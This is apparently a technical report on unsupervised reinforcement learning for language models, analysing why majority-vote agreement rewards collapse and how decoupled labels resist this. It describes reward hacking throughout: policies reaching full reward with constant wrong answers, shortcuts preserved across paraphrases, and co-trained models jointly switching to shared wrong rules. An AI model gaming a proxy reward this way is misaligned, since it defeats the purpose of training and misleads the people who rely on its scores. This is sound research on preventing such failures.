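# Why decoupling answer generation from the agreement check resists reward collapse

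## How agreement becomes a reward, and what decoupling changes

A language model can improve at reasoning without an answer key if its training rewards answers that agree with other answers. In the simplest version, the model samples several answers to a question and earns a reward for each one that matches the most common answer. This training often raises accuracy at first and then ends in reward collapse, in which the reward nears its maximum while accuracy falls and the outputs degenerate, sometimes into the same wrong answer to every question. Decoupling, a proposed remedy, still rewards agreement but compares each answer with a reference answer from another source, such as the model's answers to a reworded question, a slowly updated copy of the model, or a separately trained model. Whether this should work, and for how long, depends on how much the model still influences the reference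 answer.

### Training with an answer key

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding its responses to questions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses. A response sampled from the policy is a rollout, which on a mathematics problem consists of working and a final answer. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with the answer key and returns a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the best-known example. The model attempted mathematics and code problems and, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise.

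For a question $x$ with correct answer $a$ and a rollout $y$, the reward is $r = 1$ if $\mathrm{ans}(y) = a$ and $r = 0$ otherwise, where $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer that the program extracts. This reward can't be computed without $a$. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give two reasons why correct answers are becoming scarce. Further progress needs harder problems, which take more human labour to label, and once a model reaches or passes expert level in a field, few people can supply reliable answers at all. Computer code and formal proofs are partial exceptions because a compiler or proof checker can verify them, but most questions have no such checker.

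### A majority vote in place of the key

Two groups proposed much the same substitute in 2025: Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The policy produces $G$ rollouts to one question. A program groups them by final answer and takes the most frequent answer, the majority vote, as if it were the correct one. An answer that a model produces and that training then treats as correct is a pseudo-label. With $\hat a(x)$ for the pseudo-label, the self-agreement reward of rollout $y_i$ is

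$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_b \sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_j) = b], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \hat a(x)].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The "majority" answer is the one with the most votes, even if it has less than half of them. The only change from training on an answer key is that $\hat a(x)$ replaces $a$. Shafayat and colleagues sample 32 rollouts per question and use all of them for both voting and training. Rollouts without a readable final answer do not vote, and a question drops out of the update if none of its rollouts has a readable answer. Zuo and colleagues let 64 rollouts vote and train on 32 of them, which saves computation.

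The most common answer can stand in for the true label because wrong answers tend to scatter while correct ones coincide, which makes it right more often than a single rollout. The reward can also be accurate when the label is wrong. A wrong rollout should receive 0, and a wrong label still gives it 0 as long as the rollout's answer differs from that label. Zuo and colleagues tracked the accuracy of both labels and rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. At the start of training, the majority vote was correct on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given. The base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong rollouts differed from the wrong label.

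This protection weakens as the policy becomes more consistent. On a question with a wrong label, let $s$ be the share of rollouts that give the labelled answer and $c$ the share that give the correct one. Both groups receive the wrong reward, so the accuracy of the rewards is $1 - s - c$. When nearly all rollouts give the same wrong answer, nearly every reward is wrong. The 92% figure therefore applies to a policy whose answers are still scattered early in training, and agreement training reduces that scatter.

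Some related methods drop the vote and reward the policy directly for low entropy or high confidence in the tokens it produces. The agreement argument does not cover these methods.

### One group of eight rollouts

A reward has to become a change in the weights, and the usual route is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Some older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a response should have earned. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the other rollouts to the same question. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage,

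$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it usually adds a penalty for departing from a reference model.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 and the policy samples eight rollouts. Five end in 15, two in 12 and one in 9. The majority vote is 15, so the five rollouts ending in 15 receive a reward of 1 and the other three receive 0. Only the rollout ending in 9 is rewarded correctly. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$. Each rollout ending in 15 gets the advantage $0.375 / 0.484 \approx +0.77$, and each of the other three gets $-0.625 / 0.484 \approx -1.29$. The update therefore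 makes the wrong answer 15 more likely and both correct rollouts less likely.

After enough updates in that direction, the group might contain seven rollouts ending in 15 and one ending in a different answer. Each of the seven now has an advantage of about $+0.38$, and the other has about $-2.65$. The second value is so large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards are the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this side effect for questions that a model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When all eight answers agree, every reward equals the mean of 1, and the standard deviation is 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is exactly 0. Subtracting the mean without dividing also gives 0. The reward then produces no update on that question, whether the shared answer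 is right or wrong, and only the penalty for leaving the reference model still acts.

### Moving the label outside the group

The argument for decoupling starts from the fact that the self-agreement reward measures agreement regardless of correctness. In the group above, the average reward is 5/8, the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. Because the policy produces both the answers and the label they are compared with, it can raise the reward by giving more uniform answers. Taken to the extreme, this favours a policy that gives the same response to every question. Shafayat and colleagues state that conclusion explicitly, and some real runs have collapsed to the answer 0.

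A decoupled check takes the label from outside the group of rollouts that it scores. The same eight rollouts then receive different advantages depending on what the outside source answers:

| Label | Rollouts with reward 1 | Advantage of each "15" | Advantage of each "12" | Advantage of the "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, from the group itself or from outside | 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 12, from outside or from an answer key | 2 of 8 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
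| 7, from outside, matching no rollout | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Decoupling has an effect only on questions where the outside label differs from the policy's own majority answer. If both are 15, it changes nothing. If the outside label is different, converging further on 15 no longer raises the reward, because rollouts are rewarded for matching the outside label instead. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-RL* that two separately trained models do not make exactly the same errors, so one model's vote can correct the other's. They add that two models that behave almost identically would keep reinforcing the same mistakes, however cleanly a method separated them.

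The last row of the table shows a limit that the informal argument tends to omit. When no rollout matches the label, all rewards are 0 and all advantages are 0. So if the policy has already become unanimous on 15 and the outside label is 12, the reward doesn't push it towards 12. The policy's answer can change only through updates on other questions, since all questions share the same weights, or through the penalty for leaving the reference model. A decoupled check can remove the incentive to become uniformly wrong, but it can do little to reverse that state once training has reached it.

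### Three senses in which a policy controls its label

The policy controls the label most directly within a batch. Under self-agreement, the rollouts that earn the reward also vote on the label. One rollout rarely decides the vote, but the rollouts share the policy's tendencies, and a tendency strong enough to win the vote is rewarded in the same step. The version with 64 voting rollouts and 32 training rollouts does not change this, because all 64 come from the same policy answering the same question. If the label comes from other rollouts, the scored rollouts no longer vote on it, but they may still share tendencies with the rollouts that do, as happens when the same weights answer both a question and its paraphrase.

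None of the methods discussed here controls the label by gradient. To do so, the training algorithm would have to compute how a change in the weights would alter the label, and change the weights accordingly. The policy-gradient update has the form $\hat A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to question $x$. The label enters only through $\hat A$, which the algorithm treats as a fixed number. Self-agreement training still collapses, so collapse does not require a gradient through the label. Because all the arrangements lack this gradient, its absence cannot explain why some last longer than others.

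The policy can also influence its labels over many steps. Each update makes the current majority answer more likely, and the next vote starts from the changed policy. He and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. It can occur even when the label is fixed within each step, as long as the source of the labels changes with the policy between steps. This matters for any claim that decoupling breaks the feedback loop, because a method may prevent the policy from changing its label within a step but still let it change its labels over the course of training.

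### Five arrangements

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, test both places where a method can separate answer generation from the agreement check. Their input-side version uses another model, Qwen3-32B, to reword each training question. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each is the label for rollouts on the other. The scored rollouts do not count toward the majority that sets their own label, but the labels still come from the current policy, and Zhang and colleagues describe the supervision as "partially entangled" with it.

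Their model-side version takes the labels from a teacher whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. At step $k$ the teacher's weights become

$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha_k\, \tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1 - \alpha_k)\, \theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the policy's weights and $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 in the course of training. A single step of the policy therefore shifts the teacher by 1% of the gap between them at the start, and by 0.01% at the end. Zhang and colleagues claim, accurately, that this breaks the single-step feedback loop. Over a longer stretch the small shifts add up. In a run of 300 steps on this schedule, the starting weights make up a little under a quarter of the final teacher. A little over half comes from the policies of the first 150 steps and the rest from the policies of the last 150. By then the teacher is largely an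 average of what the policy has been during training.

Setting $\alpha_k = 1$ throughout gives a frozen teacher, which Zhang and colleagues include as a comparison. A frozen teacher can be a copy of the initial policy or any other model with fixed weights.

Yang and colleagues train the policy alongside a peer model, which often comes from a different model family. The two models share neither weights nor gradients. Both answer every question, and each is rewarded for matching the other's majority vote. The algorithm computes all labels before it updates either model. A model can still influence its own training indirectly, because the policy's labels train the peer, and the peer's labels then train the policy. With three or more models, Yang and colleagues arrange the labelling in a ring, which makes this feedback path longer but does not remove it.

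| Arrangement | Source of the label | Do the scored rollouts vote on it? | Can the label drift with the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | The policy, on the same question | Yes | Yes, from one step to the next |
| Paraphrase | The policy, on a reworded question | No, though the same weights produce both sets of answers | Yes, from one step to the next |
| EMA teacher | A moving average of the policy's weights | No | Yes, with a delay |
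| Frozen teacher | A model with fixed weights | No | No |
| Co-trained peer | A second model with its own weights | No | Yes, because the peer learns from the policy's labels |

Methods can combine these arrangements. Zhang and colleagues also have the EMA teacher answer the reworded question, and Yang and colleagues give one of two peers the original wording and the other a paraphrase. Only the frozen teacher rules out drift, because it never changes, but this also prevents its labels from improving as the policy does. Zhang and colleagues chose a moving teacher so that the labels could improve, but the teacher's updates can also carry the policy's errors into the labels.

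## Why self-agreement can be maximised without correct answers

Suppose that on one question the policy gives answer $b$ with probability $p_b$. Two independent rollouts then agree with probability

$$S = \sum_b p_b^2.$$

This sum is the policy's expected agreement with itself. If $p_{\max}$ is the largest of the probabilities, then $S \le p_{\max} \sum_b p_b = p_{\max} \le 1$. The sum reaches 1 only when $p_{\max} = 1$, so the policy must give the same answer every time. That answer can be wrong, because the formula does not depend on which answer is correct. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer has $S = 1$, while one that is right in 60% of its rollouts and spreads the rest evenly over four wrong answers has $S = 0.36 + 4 \times 0.01 = 0.40$.

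The majority-vote reward has the same maximisers. Its average over a group is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, and this share is certain to be 1 only if the policy is deterministic. EMPO, a method in the survey by He and colleagues, also has these maximisers. It rewards each rollout with the share of rollouts whose answers mean the same as its own, so with $n$ rollouts its expected reward is $1/n + (1 - 1/n)S$, which increases with $S$.

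With $N$ questions and $M$ possible answers, there are $M^N$ ways to fix one answer per question, and all of them maximise the reward. One of them is correct throughout, and $M$ of them give the same answer to every question. For 100 questions and 1,000 possible answers, that makes 1,000 constant policies among $10^{300}$ maximisers. The penalty for leaving the reference model distinguishes between maximisers, but not by whether they are correct. Always giving answer $b$ incurs a penalty of at least $-\ln p_b$, where $p_b$ is the answer's probability under the reference model, so the maximiser with the smallest penalty on each question gives the answer that the reference model already gave most often. Full reward is therefore compatible with a constant answer but does not explain why training would arrive at one, so the explanation has to come from the path that training takes.

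### The average update on one question

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out this path for the simplest case, a question with two possible answers, + and −, and three rollouts per update. The policy gives + with probability $p$. Its logit is $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive when + is the more likely answer and 0 when the two are tied. A rewarded rollout ending in + pushes $z$ up by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and a rewarded rollout ending in − pushes it down in proportion to $p$. The average push over all groups that the policy might sample is

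$$F(z) = p(1-p)\,\bigl(\Pr[\text{+ wins} \mid \text{one rollout is +}] - \Pr[\text{− wins} \mid \text{one rollout is −}]\bigr).$$

If one rollout ends in +, then + loses the vote only when both other rollouts end in −, so the first probability is $1-(1-p)^2$. By the same reasoning the second is $1-p^2$. The first exceeds the second by $2p-1$, so the average push simplifies to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

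The drift $F$ is positive when + is ahead and negative when − is ahead, so on average training favours the current majority answer. The drift is 0.048 at $p = 0.6$, peaks at 0.096 near $p = 0.79$, and falls to 0.010 by $p = 0.99$. Training therefore speeds up as one answer takes a clear lead, then slows greatly as the policy becomes certain.

With two answers and three rollouts, the expected majority-vote reward is $1 - p(1-p) = (1+S)/2$, and its slope with respect to $z$ equals the drift $F$. In this case, the average update is therefore the same as if training had differentiated through the vote, even though the update treats the label as a fixed number.

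Ding's formula applies to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which weights each rollout by its raw reward. Subtracting the group's mean reward changes the drift to $\tfrac{2}{3}F$, and GRPO changes it to $\sqrt{2}\,F$. Under REINFORCE, the average drift comes entirely from unanimous groups, because the contributions of the two-to-one splits cancel. Unanimous groups give no update under GRPO, so all of its drift comes from the splits. With three rollouts, the choice of method therefore changes the speed of the drift only by a constant factor.

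*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the general result as a "model collapse" proposition. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the policy's most likely response converges to 1, and if that response is wrong, the policy ends up exploiting the reward. The proof has two gaps. It assumes that the most likely response wins the vote in every batch, which sampling does not guarantee. It also argues that the probability must reach 1 because it keeps rising and cannot exceed 1, but a rising sequence can level off below its bound. In the two-answer case, the drift closes the second gap because $F$ is positive for every $p$ between ½ and 1, so the average motion cannot stop before $p$ reaches 1.

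He et al. prove convergence for any number of answers under the explicit assumption that the majority answer never changes during training. In the limit, the policy keeps the relative probabilities of the responses that end in the initial majority answer, and the probability of all other responses falls to zero. They call this sharpening. It selects among responses the policy could already produce, so on any one question it helps when the initial majority answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

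### Close votes and early lock-in

The assumption of a stable majority fails when two answers start close together. A few unlucky groups can then put the runner-up ahead, and the drift then favours it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. They call a question locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 0.95. None of the 1,792 questions that locked in during their extended 300-step runs changed its answer afterwards.

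Their lock-in law applies when the step size $\eta$ is small and each answer has its own logit. If the leader starts ahead of the runner-up by a logit gap $\zeta_0$, the runner-up wins with probability

$$\Pr[\text{runner-up wins}] \approx \Pr\!\left[\,Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\,\right],$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable and $\bar\sigma$ measures the sampling noise that accumulates during the race. Noise from early steps counts for more because the drift enlarges any gap that already exists, including one that noise created. In an example with ten options, two of them close, Hwang and colleagues found that the runner-up won 30% of simulated runs, as the law predicts.

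For two answers and three rollouts, $\bar\sigma$ is easy to compute. With the group mean subtracted, only two-to-one splits move the gap, each by $\tfrac{4}{9}\eta$ in one direction or the other, and at a tie they occur three quarters of the time. The variance per step is therefore $\tfrac{4}{27}\eta^2$. Let $t$ be the number of steps times $\eta$. Near a tie the gap grows like $e^{t/6}$, so noise that enters at time $t$ has its variance discounted by $e^{-t/3}$, and

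$$\bar\sigma^2 = \int_0^\infty \tfrac{4}{27}\, e^{-t/3}\, dt = \tfrac{4}{9}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At $\eta = 0.02$, an answer that starts at 48% against 52% wins about 20% of the time, and one that starts at 45% against 55% wins less than 2% of the time. Half of the noise that decides the outcome enters in roughly the first 100 steps, while reaching a probability of 0.95 from such a start typically takes more than 1,000. The majority would always win under the average drift alone, and a clear majority almost always wins even with noise, but the majority can lose when the answers start nearly tied.

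In a network, the answers' logits are not independent, so an update that lowers a trailing answer can also lower one of the two leaders more than the other. Hwang and colleagues show that this spillover can make the runner-up win even without noise. When they applied the simple law to language models answering multiple-choice questions, they had to multiply its step size by 12 to 40 to match the outcomes. The version that includes spillover used no fitted constants and predicted the winning answers better than a logistic model fitted to the outcomes.

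### From separate answers to a common one

None of this explains why many questions should end at the same answer. If training sharpened the answers to each question separately, each question would settle on roughly its own initial majority answer. Suppose a policy gives its majority answer with probability 0.62 on every question, and that answer is right on 80% of questions. A single rollout is correct about 57% of the time at the start. Separate sharpening would raise this to 80% and leave it there, with the other 20% of questions stuck at their own wrong answers. That would account for the early gains of self-agreement training, but not for accuracy that later falls below its starting point, or for collapse that depends on the number of training questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* gives answering 0 to every mathematics problem as its example of reward hacking, but its proposition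 covers one question at a time.

Ding's model adds the missing connection between questions. It has $N$ questions with two answers each, and the logit of question $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$. The parameter $v$ is common to all questions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it moves each logit. This makes $v$ the simplest example of a shared direction, a change in the weights that moves the answers to many questions the same way. In a language model, $v$ would stand for anything with this effect, such as a bias towards a particular answer token, a preferred number or a formatting habit.

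Each training step draws a random batch and averages the updates. Any given question supplies a $1/N$ share of the training signal, so its own parameter moves at the average rate $\dot u_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i)$, where the dot means the rate of change per training step. The common parameter moves at the average rate $\dot v = \eta\lambda \langle F \rangle$, where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average drift over all questions. Inserting both rates into the formula for $z_i$ gives

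$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle.$$

The first term is the question's own sharpening, which slows as the training set grows. The second is the shared drift, whose strength does not depend on $N$ because $v$ receives signal from every question. $\lambda$ is squared because it scales both the questions' effect on $v$ and $v$'s effect on the questions.

### The unstable window

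Ding starts from a balanced set in which half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, all with logits of the same size $m$. The drifts then cancel, $\langle F \rangle = 0$, and $v$ stays where it is. What matters is whether this balance survives a small disturbance. Suppose that sampling noise shifts all logits by a small amount $w$ towards +. Half the questions now have logit $m + w$ and half have $-m + w$, and the average drift becomes

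$$\langle F \rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F(m+w) - F(m-w)\bigr] \approx F'(m)\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot w \approx \eta\lambda^2 F'(m)\,w.$$

A shift towards + makes the questions that lean towards + more certain and those that lean towards − less certain. If $F$ is rising at $m$, the push from the more certain questions strengthens and the opposing push from the less certain ones weakens, so the shift grows. If $F$ is falling at $m$, the push towards + weakens and the opposing push strengthens, so the shift shrinks and the balance is restored.

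The slope of the drift, $F' = p(1-p)\bigl[\tfrac12 - 6(p-\tfrac12)^2\bigr]$, is positive when $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.79, or equivalently when $|z|$ is below $z^* = \ln(2+\sqrt3) \approx 1.32$. In this range, a set of undecided questions amplifies any shared bias, however small.

While the common shift is being amplified, the questions are also sharpening and will eventually leave the window. Collapse occurs only if the shift becomes large enough before then to flip the questions that lean the other way. Otherwise, the shift fades and the questions keep their separate answers.

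### The critical number of questions

The size of the logits grows at the rate $\dot m = \frac{\eta}{N}F(m)$. Dividing the growth rate of the shift by this rate removes time from the calculation:

$$\frac{d \ln w}{dm} = \lambda^2 N\, \frac{F'(m)}{F(m)}.$$

Integrating from the initial size $m_0$ to the edge of the window gives the total growth of $\ln w$,

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N G, \qquad G = \ln\frac{F(z^*)}{F(m_0)}.$$

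Here $G$ depends only on the initial confidence and is unrelated to the group size that had the same letter earlier. A shift of initial size $\delta$ leaves the window about $e^\Lambda$ times larger. Collapse requires it to reach a size of order 1, which happens once $\Lambda$ is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)$. The critical number of questions is therefore

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}.$$

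Collapse is more likely when the training set has more questions. Sharpening takes time proportional to the number of questions, $N$, but the shared shift grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$, so a larger $N$ gives the shift more time to grow before sharpening finishes.

The formula does not fix $\delta$, which comes from sampling noise, so Ding ran the model with actual rollouts, votes and random batches. Collapse set in at $\Lambda \approx 2.6$, which corresponds to a roughly 14-fold growth of the shift. Fits to individual settings ranged from 2.1 to 3.6. For an initial logit of 0.5, where the majority answer has a probability of 0.62, $F(0.5) = 0.0576$ and $F(z^*) = 0.0962$, so $G = \ln 1.67 \approx 0.51$. The threshold is then

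$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{0.01 \times 0.514} \approx 500 \quad\text{for } \lambda = 0.1, \qquad N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{0.04 \times 0.514} \approx 126 \quad\text{for } \lambda = 0.2.$$

| $\lambda$ | Questions | $\lambda^2 N G$ | Growth factor of a small shift | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 0.66 | 1.9 | Questions keep separate answers |
| 0.1 | 512 | 2.6 | 14 | At the threshold |
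| 0.1 | 2,048 | 10.5 | 37,000 | One common answer |
| 0.2 | 128 | 2.6 | 14 | At the threshold |
| 0.2 | 512 | 10.5 | 37,000 | One common answer |

In the simulations, the threshold was 536 questions for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 100 for $\lambda = 0.2$. The gap is wider than a single constant would give because a larger $\lambda$ also lets more noise into the shared parameter, which helps start the shift.

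Ding chose these illustrative values of $\lambda$ for the simulations and did not measure them in a language model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold falls in the range of dataset sizes where He and colleagues saw training become unstable. This match is not evidence for the model, because $\lambda$ is a free parameter and could be set to produce it. The model's testable predictions are about how the threshold moves when other quantities change.

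### What moves the threshold

At $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial logit of 0.5, accuracy in the collapsing runs fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999. The probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as $N$ increased by a factor of three or four. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings ended differently, and noise determined each outcome within about the first 100 of 300 passes through the questions. A single question can lock in early in a similar way, but here the noise determines the outcome for the whole set. Hwang and colleagues point out that Ding's theory concerns the risk that questions collapse together and does not give the probability of each answer on a particular question.

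Initial confidence has a large effect. At $\lambda = 0.1$, raising the initial logit from 0.15 to 1.1 raised the threshold from 189 to 8,740 questions. When every question started outside the window, none flipped, even in runs ten times as long. In a set with mixed confidence, collapse depends on whether the slope $F'$, averaged over all questions, is positive. With 30% of the questions at a logit of 0.3 and the rest at 2.0, the average was slightly positive and the set collapsed, but only at about 14,700 questions. With initial logits spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, about 40% of the questions started inside the window, but the average slope was negative and no run collapsed, even with 24,000 questions. Batch size mattered much less, since a 16-fold increase roughly doubled the threshold.

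Settings closer to practice raise the threshold. Larger groups of rollouts narrow the window, and under GRPO the simulated threshold rose from 548 questions with three rollouts to 1,557 with sixteen. Adam, an optimiser commonly used for language models, rescales each parameter's updates and raised the threshold about ninefold at $\lambda = 0.2$. Policies with three, four or six possible answers collapsed at a slightly lower $\Lambda$ of 2.1 to 2.2. A threshold remained in all of these variants, so Ding's explanation does not depend on the two-answer setup, but the figures of 500 and 126 are specific to one configuration.

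Shared parameters can also protect against collapse. In a network that generalises, becoming more certain about one question can make the policy more certain of its existing answers to others. Ding adds a second shared parameter with this effect and strength $\mu$. It speeds up sharpening across the whole set, so the questions leave the unstable window sooner, and the threshold becomes

$$N_c = \frac{1}{\lambda^2 G/\Lambda_c - \mu^2},$$

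where $\Lambda_c \approx 2.6$ is the simulated threshold for $\Lambda$. When $\mu^2$ reaches $\lambda^2 G/\Lambda_c$, the denominator is 0 and no number of questions causes collapse. For an initial logit of 0.5 this takes a $\mu^2$ of only about a fifth of $\lambda^2$. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu$ of at least 0.05, no run collapsed with up to 32,768 questions. Whether more data destabilises training therefore depends on the balance between the two couplings as well as on the size of the dataset.

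### Assumptions behind the threshold

The model leaves out the reasoning that precedes a final answer, so it can't describe outputs that become very short or repetitive. It also represents a change of answer as a change in one number, whereas a real policy reaches its answers through thousands of tokens, and a shared direction could affect any of them.

The equations also replace the random updates with their average (the mean-field drift) and keep the noise only as the initial shift $\delta$. This approximation is accurate when steps are small. In one simulated setting with very large batches and proportionally larger steps, all runs collapsed, contrary to the prediction.

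The balanced start is a favourable assumption. If a fraction $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ of the questions leans towards +, the average drift is $2\varepsilon F(m)$ from the beginning, and the shared parameter moves even without noise. Training sets in which some answers are more common than others would have this imbalance. In the model, collapse would then occur with fewer questions, most likely towards the answer that was already common.

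The model has a single shared direction of constant strength, while real networks have many shared directions whose strengths change during training. In Ding's tests on a small Transformer, runs collapsed more often than predicted from measurements of the initial network. The drift $F$ also applies only when the policy's own rollouts set the label. If the label comes from another source, the average update takes a different form, and the window and the threshold have to be derived again.

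## Which degenerate strategies survive a decoupled check

An outside label changes which policies earn full reward. For one question, let $p_b$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $b$, and let $L_b$ be the probability that the outside source returns $b$ as the label. The source samples its answers separately from the scored rollouts, so the expected reward of a rollout is

$$R = \sum_b p_b L_b \;\le\; \max_b L_b.$$

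The policy reaches this limit by always giving the answer the source is most likely to return. The highest reward still goes to a policy that gives the same answer every time, as under self-agreement, but that answer now has to match the source's. How many degenerate policies this excludes depends on where $L_b$ comes from and whether it changes with the policy.

### Rules that ignore the wording

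Under a paraphrase check, $L_b$ is the probability that $b$ wins the vote on the other wording. The reward reaches 1 only if the policy is certain of its answer to both wordings and the two answers match. With $N$ questions in two wordings each and $M$ possible answers, there are $M^{2N}$ deterministic policies. Self-agreement gives all of them full reward, while a paraphrase check gives it to only $M^N$. For 100 questions and 1,000 answers, that is $10^{300}$ policies out of $10^{600}$. The check excludes almost every deterministic policy, but all 1,000 constant policies pass because they give the same answer to every wording.

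A wrong strategy also passes the check if it gives the same answer to the original question and the rewritten one. Most of the rewrites that Yang and colleagues used place a problem in a concrete scenario and roughly double its length. One original problem asks for the shortest angle bisector of a triangle with sides 14, 14 and 26. The rewrite describes a triangular park with the same side lengths and asks for the shortest of three paths that each bisect a corner. A policy that based its answer on the length of the question would usually answer the two versions differently and lose reward. A policy that always returned the largest number in the question, which is a paraphrase-preserved shortcut, would answer 26 both times and earn full reward, although the correct answer is $3\sqrt3$. A stable misconception passes for the same reason, since a policy with a wrong formula for angle bisectors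 can apply it to both versions.

*Self-Harmony* (2025) states the assumption behind such checks, which is that support for wrong answers varies from one wording to another while support for the correct answer does not. Its method pools both wordings and picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of the two probabilities. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.35 on both wordings, and a wrong answer has 0.65 on one and 0.10 on the other. Adding the probabilities would favour the wrong answer, 0.75 to 0.70, but the harmonic mean favours the correct one, 0.35 to 0.17. If the wrong answer instead had probability 0.5 on both wordings, it would win under either rule. The assumption fails for stable misconceptions, and it fails completely for a constant answer, which has probability 1 on every wording.

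### Teachers that stay fixed and teachers that follow

With a frozen teacher, $L_b$ never changes. The best policy gives the answer most likely to win the teacher's vote on each question. Barring ties, there is exactly one such policy, compared with $M^N$ under self-agreement. The highest possible reward can be below 1. If the answer most likely to win the vote on a question does so only 70% of the time, no policy can average more than 0.7 on that question. The best policy also reproduces the teacher's errors, so on the training questions it is exactly as accurate as the answers most likely to win the vote.

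A constant answer is optimal here only if it is the teacher's most common answer to every question. Its average reward equals the share of labels that match it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a self-agreement run that ended with nearly every answer equal to 1, although only about 2.4% of the correct answers were 1. If a frozen teacher also answered 1 about 2.4% of the time, a policy that always answers 1 would earn an average reward of about 0.024, instead of the full reward it earns under self-agreement.

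An EMA teacher gives the same protection within a single step, but the protection fades if the policy stays where it is. Once the policy has settled on a rule, the teacher's weights converge to the policy's, and its labels become the policy's majority answers. Further training then leaves any deterministic policy unchanged, just as under self-agreement. Unlike under self-agreement, though, a policy that suddenly switched to a constant answer would lose almost all its reward until the teacher caught up. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the teacher closes 63% of its distance to a settled policy in about 100 steps. With $\alpha = 0.9999$, it needs about 10,000, so a run of a few hundred steps may end long before the teacher catches up.

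Zhang and colleagues give 0.9999 as the final value of $\alpha$, but their printed formula ends at exactly 1. In principle, a teacher following the printed formula would stop updating by the last step and keep whatever rule it had learned by then.

If the EMA teacher labels each question from its paraphrase, training can settle only on policies that give both wordings the same answer. Combining the EMA teacher with paraphrasing permanently rules out degenerate strategies whose answers depend on wording, but it only delays the others.

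### Rules that two models can share

Two co-trained peers both earn full reward when each is certain of its answers and they agree on every question. Of the $M^{2N}$ pairs of deterministic policies, $M^N$ meet this condition. The count is the same as for a paraphrase check because the second model takes the place of the second wording. Any rule that both models can follow survives, such as always giving the same answer, picking the largest number in the question, or repeating a misconception that both learned from similar training data. These strategies also survive in a ring of three or more models, because models that all follow the same rule still agree.

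One peer cannot gain reward by switching to a constant answer while the other keeps answering the questions, but both can gain if they switch together. Economists encountered the same problem in peer prediction, the design of payments for reports that nobody can verify.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the "shared-error floor" as the probability that all models in a panel agree on one wrong answer, an error that no agreement signal can detect. In its model, an erring model gives a wrong answer common to the panel with probability $s$ and a wrong answer of its own otherwise. For two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions, with $s = 0.5$, the floor is about 2% if they err independently and 7.5% if they always err on the same questions. Yang and colleagues found that real pairs of models gave matching wrong answers on 1.8% to 5.2% of problems before training. Training can increase this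 overlap because it rewards the two models for agreeing.

### The average update with an outside label

We have to derive the drift again to find which of the surviving policies training approaches, because their number does not determine this. The stability calculation below extends Ding's model of two answers and three rollouts to outside labels. We derived it for this report, so it is not a published result, and it keeps the original model's simplifications.

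Let the policy give + with probability $p$, and let the source of the label give + with probability $p'$. Three votes from the source produce the label + with probability

$$V(p') = p'^2(3 - 2p').$$

A rollout ending in + now earns the reward with probability $V(p')$, and one ending in − earns it with probability $1 - V(p')$. Each rewarded rollout moves the policy's logit as before, so the average push is

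$$D = p(1-p)V(p') - (1-p)p\,[1 - V(p')] = p(1-p)\,[2V(p') - 1].$$

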